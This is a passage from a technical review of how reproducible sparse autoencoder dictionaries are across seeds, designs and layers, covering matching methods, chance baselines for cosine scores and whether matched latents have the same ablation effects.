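The effect of dictionary width on stability apparently depends on the layer, even within one small model. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, the stable share rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7. The layer 4 result contrasts with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries are less stable.

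### More training data

*Diminishing Returns* might suggest that extra data are a waste, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that this depends on the goal. The paper compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It uses the same two matchings and the same threshold of 0.7 as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

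| Training tokens | ReLU, matchings agree | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, matchings agree | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

The reconstructions converged much sooner than the dictionary did. Even with 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did, but only one latent in fifty was shared. A researcher who checks only the reconstruction could therefore conclude far too early that the dictionary has converged.

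The paper interprets the high agreement between the two matchings as a sign that latents have recognizable counterparts before their directions align closely. This interpretation may be too generous, because autoencoders often start with identical encoder and decoder directions for each latent. Two untrained autoencoders would then show 100% agreement between the matchings, even if their directions were unrelated. The share of latents that also pass the cosine test is more informative.

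The runs may also have started from the same weights. The paper lists three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). With many thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance. Shared starting weights would make the dictionaries more alike than independent seeds would, especially after little training.

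It is also unclear how much higher the sharing could go, because even two runs of 500 million tokens each wouldn't agree perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and compared runs of equal length. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. More training data reduces the dependence on the seed but doesn't seem to remove it.

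### TopK against a penalty on the codes

Researchers disagree about which design is more reproducible. The older design uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute codes. Song and colleagues cite the uniqueness theorem in favor of TopK, but the experiments point both ways:

| Experiment | Measure | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK or BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
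| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | 81% | 52% |
| *Diminishing Returns*, Gemma-2-2B, 50 million tokens | Latents shared with the reference | 47% | 29% |

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. They suggest that TopK makes training more sensitive to the seed because its output jumps when one latent displaces another from the top k.

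Dead latents, which never or almost never fire, are the most likely reason why Song and colleagues got the opposite result. A dead latent receives little or no training signal, so it stays near its random starting direction and has no real counterpart in another run. Song and colleagues note that their ReLU autoencoders had many dead latents and that these lowered the average. If the dead latents had cosines of about 0.1 and the rest matched as well as in the TopK autoencoders, about half of the latents would have to be dead to explain the whole gap on Pythia-160M.

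Their results for gated autoencoders fit this explanation. These autoencoders also have an L1 penalty, but a separate part of the encoder decides which latents fire. They had fewer dead latents and a PW-MCC of 0.74, so the penalty alone can't explain poor consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training loss term that revives dead latents, and only 0.3% of the latents in their ReLU autoencoder were unstable.

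ReLU autoencoders were more reproducible than TopK autoencoders, but they reconstructed less accurately with about the same number of active latents. In the experiment on GPT-2, ReLU explained 83% of the variance with 62 active latents, compared with 89% for TopK with 64. When reconstruction was similar, ReLU was still more reproducible but needed almost three times as many active latents. A ReLU autoencoder with 91 active latents explained 85.6% of the variance, and 76% of its latents were stable, while TopK with 32 active latents explained 86.2%, and 62% were stable.

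The last row of the table is weaker evidence for ReLU. If the runs did start from the same weights, dead latents would stay at their initial values in both runs and match almost perfectly, which would raise the score of the design with more of them. The ranking also depends on the threshold. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, BatchTopK had a larger share of shared latents than ReLU at a cosine of 0.5 (49% versus 41%) but a smaller one at 0.7 (18% versus 30%).

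An L1 penalty seems to give more reproducible latents than TopK as long as most latents stay alive. The uniqueness theorem doesn't predict this, which is another reason not to treat TopK's high PW-MCC as confirming it. A comparison of designs should report the number of dead latents next to the score, since excluding dead latents from the score could reverse the ranking.

### Does one-to-one matching change the result?

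Two of these studies tested directly whether the Hungarian algorithm gives different results from matching each latent to its nearest neighbor. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents was essentially the same with either method. The average cosine was slightly higher with nearest neighbors, and it followed the same trend when they changed the width, the number of active latents or the length of training. The Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbor, except when that neighbor was already paired with another latent.

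Gerasimov and colleagues used best matches for their main results and repeated the test with one-to-one matching. Of the latents matched by at least one method, 97.8% were matched by both. Any latent whose one-to-one partner has a cosine of at least 0.7 also has a best match of at least 0.7, so one-to-one matching can only remove latents from the best-match set. Requiring each latent to have a different partner therefore removed about 2% of the matched latents. If 75% of latents have a best match in a typical second run, one-to-one matching would lower this to about 73%.

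That is a negligible difference for a calculation that takes much more compute. Latents in these dictionaries rarely had the same closest partner, which is an empirical finding because the separation argument rules out shared partners only at higher thresholds or for well-separated directions.

The finding need not hold for comparisons with planted features, because two runs can make the same mistake. Take the crowded pair from earlier, in which one latent lies halfway between two similar features and two latents lie on the third. Suppose two runs both learn exactly this dictionary:

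| Comparison | Best-match score | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|
| First run with second run | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either run with the planted features | 0.983 | 0.658 |

The merged latent in one run perfectly matches a latent in the other, and so do both duplicates. The two scores agree when we compare the runs with each other and differ widely only when we compare either run with the planted features. An overlap of 0.978 between matched sets can therefore occur with any number of merged features, as long as the runs merge them in the same way.

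Closely related features can also be harder to recover consistently than the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly under every seed, but the latents assigned to the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted features poorly.

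The paper measured reappearance with best matches, so one-to-one matching can't explain the low rate. A rotation within the plane can't fully explain it either. Twenty random directions in a plane are 18° apart on average, so a latent in the plane would almost always be within 45° of one of them (a cosine of at least 0.71). If both runs had kept 20 latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match. Some of the latents must therefore have pointed partly or entirely out of the plane.

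The experiment shows that a high average can hide a group of related features that the autoencoder hasn't learned individually. It doesn't show how much the two scores would differ for that group, because the paper reports the comparison between matching methods only for GPT-2.

### Matching across layers

One-to-one matching can also compare autoencoders trained on different layers of one model, to follow a feature through the model. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) applied their method, SAE Match, to Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They used one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for each of 26 layers.

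Balagansky and colleagues match latents between JumpReLU autoencoders. Activations grow from layer to layer, and the latents' thresholds grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and divide its encoder weights by the same threshold, which leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged. They then look for the pairing with the smallest squared error between the rescaled weights.

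For decoder directions of length 1, with thresholds θ in the first layer and φ in the second, the squared distance between latent i and latent j is

θᵢ² + φⱼ² − 2 θᵢ φⱼ cos(i, j).

Because the squared thresholds have the same sum under every one-to-one pairing, the method maximizes the sum of the cosines weighted by θᵢφⱼ. A pair of latents with thresholds of 3 gets nine times the weight of a pair with thresholds of 1, whereas the MCC would weight them equally.

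A language model judged whether the descriptions of paired latents had the same meaning. Almost none did in the early layers, but the number rose after about layer 10. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues suspect that early latents respond to several unrelated things and that a short description captures only one of them.

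They also used the matching to skip a layer. They reordered one layer's codes to match the next layer's latents, then used the next layer's decoder to reconstruct the activations. From the tenth layer on, this did little harm to the model's predictions.

Paulo and Belrose object that the matching may partly recover a starting point the autoencoders shared. The team that trained Gemma Scope told them that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, so latent 500 in one layer would begin with the same direction as latent 500 in the next. Since neighboring layers have similar activations, training could move both latents to similar final directions. The method might work much worse on autoencoders with independent seeds.

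Balagansky and colleagues also paired latents by position, without any matching, and the error was high. This counts against the simplest version of this objection, because pairing by position should have worked well if most latents had stayed close to their common starting points. But a minority could still have stayed in place despite the high average error, and those latents could account for many of the best matches. Counting how many matched pairs have the same position in both dictionaries would test this without any new training.

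Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 autoencoders on each layer of GPT-2 and looked for latents with a similar direction in the next layer. Stable latents, whose directions reappear under nearly every seed, were much more likely to have one than unstable latents. Stable directions don't depend on a particular starting point, so at least some of the continuity between layers probably comes from the language model itself rather than from a shared seed.

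## When one-to-one scores mislead

Two unrelated directions are rarely at exact right angles. In D dimensions, the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/D, so a typical cosine is about 1/√D, which is 0.04 in 768 dimensions and 0.35 in 8. One-to-one matching searches a whole table of these cosines for large ones, so a dictionary that has learned nothing can still get a fairly high score.

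### What random directions score

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine of two random directions follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. Write F(x²) for the probability that one absolute cosine is at most x. If we compare a planted feature with n random latents, its best match has a cosine of at most x with probability

F(x²)ⁿ.

The median best match is the x at which this probability is 1/2. With 16 latents, that happens when a single cosine has a 4.2% chance of exceeding x, which in 8 dimensions gives x = 0.68. With 16,384 latents the chance is 0.0042%, and in 768 dimensions x is 0.147. That agrees with the 0.15 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for their benchmark.

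Their paper also offers a shortcut, √(ln N / D) for N directions, but it gives only 0.11 for the same benchmark. The usual approximation for the largest of N Gaussian values has a 2 under the root, √(2 ln N / D), and gives 0.16, which is much closer. A baseline computed with the shortcut will be about a quarter too low.

The one-to-one score has a somewhat lower chance level than the best-match score, because two features can't share a latent. In 768 dimensions the difference is small, since a feature's second-best match is almost as good as its best. For 16 planted features and 16 latents in 8 dimensions, the one-to-one chance level is a little above 0.6 by a rough calculation.

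The standard autoencoder of Song and colleagues scored 0.63 in that setting, so its final dictionary was hardly closer to the planted one than random directions would be. Counting matches above a threshold would not have solved the problem, because 44% of planted features would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.7 with some random latent. Signed cosines help a little, lowering the median best match from 0.68 to 0.60.

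The simplest safeguard is a random-dictionary baseline. The experimenter generates random directions with the same width and dimension as the learned dictionary, runs the same matching, and averages the result over several draws. We can then rescale a score so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Correcting for a chance level of 0.62 lowers the TopK autoencoder's score in the same test from 0.97 to 0.92, and lowers a score of 0.63 to 0.03. The correction matters much less in SynthSAEBench, where chance is about 0.15 and a score of 0.75 becomes 0.71.

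Random baselines have already changed how researchers interpret other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automatic interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing.

### When random directions are too easy a baseline

The formula assumes that the directions spread evenly around the origin and that the two dictionaries are independent. Either assumption can fail for a real model.

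Activations often have a mean far from zero, and directions close to the mean all point roughly the same way. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.00 after subtracting the mean. For the vision model DINOv2, it fell from 0.30 to 0.00. For any dictionary whose directions lie near such centres, the chance level is far higher than the formula predicts.

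A lack of independence between runs can matter even more. Brzozowski and Chung studied archetypal autoencoders, which are meant to make dictionaries more reproducible by building every direction as a weighted average of cluster centres. Previous comparisons had started each run from the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung repeated this setup and found that the distance between runs stayed at zero throughout training. When they gave each run its own random start, the average best-match cosine after 50 million tokens was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK autoencoders.

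The better baseline for comparing two runs is therefore the score of the same two autoencoders before training. If that score is already high, agreement after training is weak evidence about the data.

### Codes built by hand

A score can also mislead when the dictionary is far from random. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Shruti Joshi and colleagues tested the activation version of MCC, which correlates true factors with learned codes over many data points. They constructed the codes by hand instead of training a model, so every misleading score was due to the metric. The table gives their results and shows whether each problem also affects matching by decoder direction.

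| Codes | MCC | With decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, half as many codes as samples | 0.83 | Same problem, but the number of dimensions replaces the number of samples |
| Mixtures of strongly correlated factors | Close to 1 | Same problem if the planted directions are similar |
| An exact copy of one factor out of ten | 1.0 | Same problem if we divide by the smaller width |
| Each factor spread over several codes | 0.85, falling to 0.65 | Only if the latents point in different directions |

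The correlation of two lists of n measurements is the cosine between them after subtracting each list's mean, which leaves n − 1 free dimensions. Correlations of Gaussian noise therefore follow the distribution given above for random directions, with D = n − 1. Collecting more data points lowers the chance level of the activation version but not of the decoder version, where D is the fixed dimension of the activation vectors.

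The 0.83 figure itself looks too high. The paper lists it beside a theoretical value of 0.48, which the formula √(2 ln m / n) gives for m = 10 codes and n = 20 samples. The exact distribution gives a median best match of 0.42 in that case, and requiring one-to-one matches can't raise the average. The observed value would fit if the correlations came from only four samples, a fifth of the data, which is the share the paper holds out when it tests other metrics.

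The paper's formula also doesn't support its rule of thumb that MCC is unreliable once the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. With 500 codes and 1,000 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the formula gives 0.11. With 4,096 codes and 400 samples, it gives 0.20. The number of samples matters far more than the ratio, and computing a noise baseline is safer than relying on either.

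For correlated factors, the paper works out a small example. Take three factors, the last two with a correlation of ρ. One code copies the first factor, and the other two codes are both the sum of the last two factors. Each of these mixed codes has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with both factors in the mixture, so

MCC = (1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)) / 3.

This is 0.80 when ρ is 0 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9, although the codes are the same sums in both cases.

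For decoder directions, the formula holds with ρ replaced by the cosine between the two planted features. Suppose this cosine is 0.9 and two latents both lie halfway between the features. One-to-one matching gives each feature its own partner and a score of 0.98, even though neither latent distinguishes the two features. A search for near-identical decoder columns would find this fault. In the crowded pair discussed earlier, only one latent lay halfway between the features, so one-to-one matching revealed the shortage. Correlation between the times when the features are active does not directly affect decoder cosines, but it can lead the autoencoder to learn mixtures.

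Dropping nine factors out of ten leaves MCC at 1.0 because the average covers only the matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues find that R², which measures how well a regression on all the codes predicts the factors, falls to about 0.1 in the same test. But R² doesn't work for comparing directions in an overcomplete dictionary, because any 768 linearly independent latents can reproduce every direction in 768 dimensions as a weighted sum. The regression would be perfect whatever the autoencoder had learned. A better fix is to divide the sum of the matched pairs' scores by the number of planted features.

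Spreading a factor over several codes causes the opposite error. When Joshi and colleagues replaced each factor with its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85, although the two codes together determine the factor. With ten codes per factor, each active for a different range of values, MCC fell to about 0.65. Decoder matching can avoid this error. If three latents respond to weak, medium and strong occurrences of one feature but all add that feature's direction, each has a decoder cosine of 1 with that direction.

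### Close directions with different effects

The drawback of that immunity is that decoder cosines carry no information about when a latent fires. Researchers also often want to know whether a matched latent has the same effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing a latent's contribution at one layer and measuring how the model's output changed. Li then removed the latent's one-to-one match in an autoencoder trained from another seed and compared the two changes.

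A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. Each of the three settings had five autoencoders and 2,560 matched pairs:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
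| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that meet a stricter cosine rule | 255 | 993 | 1,734 |
| Pairs that meet the stricter rule but fail | 4 | 1 | 15 |

No pair passed unless both cosines were above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold still failed. As a check, Li made copies of autoencoders with the same decoder directions but shuffled encoders. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

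A short calculation shows why 0.7 is too low. Before the later layers act, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is now the cosine of the two latents' codes over all tokens, and r is the size of the second latent's codes relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, the best possible r is cρ, which leaves 1 − (cρ)². To bring this down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves at least 0.51, twice the limit, even if the two latents always fire together.

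The objection therefore applies mainly to loose thresholds. Li's stricter rule, fitted on a separate setting, requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. At most 1.6% of the pairs that met this rule failed, but it also rejects some good pairs, including 53 of the 304 that passed at layer 6.

Computing the formula above directly, with a limit of 0.25, predicted the outcome even better than the stricter cosine rule. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosine rule. It also took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, while running the later layers took about a second. But the later layers can amplify a small difference. For one pair, the error grew from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

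It is unclear how far these shares apply to language models. The autoencoders at layer 6 had 552 latents active on each token, compared with 76 in the half-width setting, so the 12% may partly reflect an unusually dense dictionary. The shares also depend on the passing limit. For layer 6, the share rises from 7.5% at a limit of 0.1 to 16% at 0.5.

### Is a split feature a mistake?

A different objection is that strict pairing assumes a single correct list of features. When a dictionary splits one feature into several latents, strict pairing counts the extra latents as surplus, even though the finer description might be just as good.

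*Who Guards the Guardians?* illustrates the point with an electrical circuit. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A learner that finds all four is right, and so is one that finds only temperature and current. Which list is better depends on its intended use.

A low one-to-one score therefore doesn't prove that the latents are meaningless. The score is still useful with planted features, because the experimenter has chosen a level of detail and can check whether the learner recovered it. If the planted data contain a hierarchy, as in SynthSAEBench, the experimenter can also compute the score separately for general and specific features. A dictionary that splits general features would then score badly on the general features and well on the specific ones.

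Splitting also seems to explain few of the failed matches between seeds. Li tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with several latents from the other run, first by adding latents one at a time, up to eight, and then by fitting a weighted sum of all of them. If one run had simply split the other's latents, many of the failed pairs should have passed with these combinations. Adding latents one at a time raised the number of passes by at most five in any setting. The weighted sum raised it from 304 to 345 in one setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in another, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in a third. Each setting had hundreds of pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or below, and at most 11 of those pairs passed with the weighted sum.

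### Features without a single direction

Some features may fill a plane or follow a curve, so they have no single direction to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out such features and that evaluating autoencoders on them is difficult.

The natural remedy is to compare subspaces. For two planes, we find the closest pair of directions, one from each plane, and record the cosine between them. We then record the cosine between the directions perpendicular to these within each plane. For the rotated dictionary discussed earlier, both of these subspace cosines are 1. If the learned plane contains one planted axis but tilts away from the other by 45°, they are 1 and 0.707, so the comparison still detects a real error.

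Subspaces need their own chance baseline, which can be much higher than the one for directions. On average, a random subspace with r of the D dimensions contains a share r/D of a direction's squared length. For a plane in 32 dimensions the share is 6%, so a close match is unlikely to arise by chance. The reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were so large that a random subspace of the same size would contain about 60% of a typical direction's squared length.

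Features that share a plane can still be individually recoverable, so this objection does not always apply. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 20 separate directions in one plane, and their autoencoders failed to recover them individually. But they partly recovered the directions by clustering data points on which a single unstable latent was active. The data contained information about the individual features that the autoencoders had missed, so a low one-to-one score was justified.

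The choice between scoring directions and scoring subspaces should therefore depend on how the experimenter made the data. If every direction in the plane is equally common, a learner can identify only the plane, but it can be expected to find individual directions if a few of them carry all the activity.

### Averages with two peaks

As the comparisons between seeds showed, a dictionary whose matches are all mediocre can have the same average cosine as one with some close matches and some failures. With planted features, the first dictionary needs more accurate directions, while the second needs to find more features.

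This objection applies to the average, not to the matching, which produces one cosine for every pair. Sorting these cosines and plotting them beside those from a random dictionary takes almost no extra work. In 768 dimensions, the unmatched features form a clear group near the random curve. In 8 dimensions, the groups overlap because one in ten random best matches has a cosine of at least 0.82, so no plot can fully separate learned features from chance matches.

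If there is no room for a plot, a few numbers can convey most of what it would show. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the average best match, the share of latents with a best match above 0.7, and the share that also pass a one-to-one test of both encoder and decoder. It counts a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. The exact cutoff hardly matters, because these cosines fall into two well-separated groups.

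### Matching by context

The transport distances from sparse coding relax one-to-one pairing by letting a feature be split among several latents, but they still compare directions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport to compare individual latents, describing each by the tokens on which it fires most strongly.

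The method has three steps:

1. For each latent, select the tokens with the largest codes and divide the codes by their sum, so that they become weights adding up to 1.
2. Represent each token by the model's activations at one common layer, even if the two latents come from different layers. Each latent is now a weighted cloud of points.
3. Compute the lowest total cost of moving one cloud's weights onto the other's. Latents that fire in similar contexts are close, even if they never fire on exactly the same token.

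Cao and colleagues developed this method for latents from different layers, where decoder directions belong to different spaces and their cosines can be misleading. They report that it matches latents more accurately than methods based on decoder vectors or on a language model's judgement. They pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, but the Hungarian algorithm could use the same distances when duplicates are a concern.

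For two runs on the same layer, context distances would correct the main weakness of decoder cosines, because two latents with identical directions but different triggers would no longer look alike. But context distances don't use the decoder, so two latents that fire on the same tokens but add different directions have a distance of 0. They also don't depend on the overall size of the codes, which Cao and colleagues count as an advantage when comparing layers.

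The size of a latent's codes matters for reproducing an ablation. If a latent has the right direction and fires on the right tokens, but its codes are only a third as large as its partner's, the formula from Li's study gives an error of (1 − 1/3)² = 0.44, well above the limit of 0.25, even though the context distance is 0. A researcher who wants to replace one latent with another therefore needs to compare both their contexts and the vectors they add.
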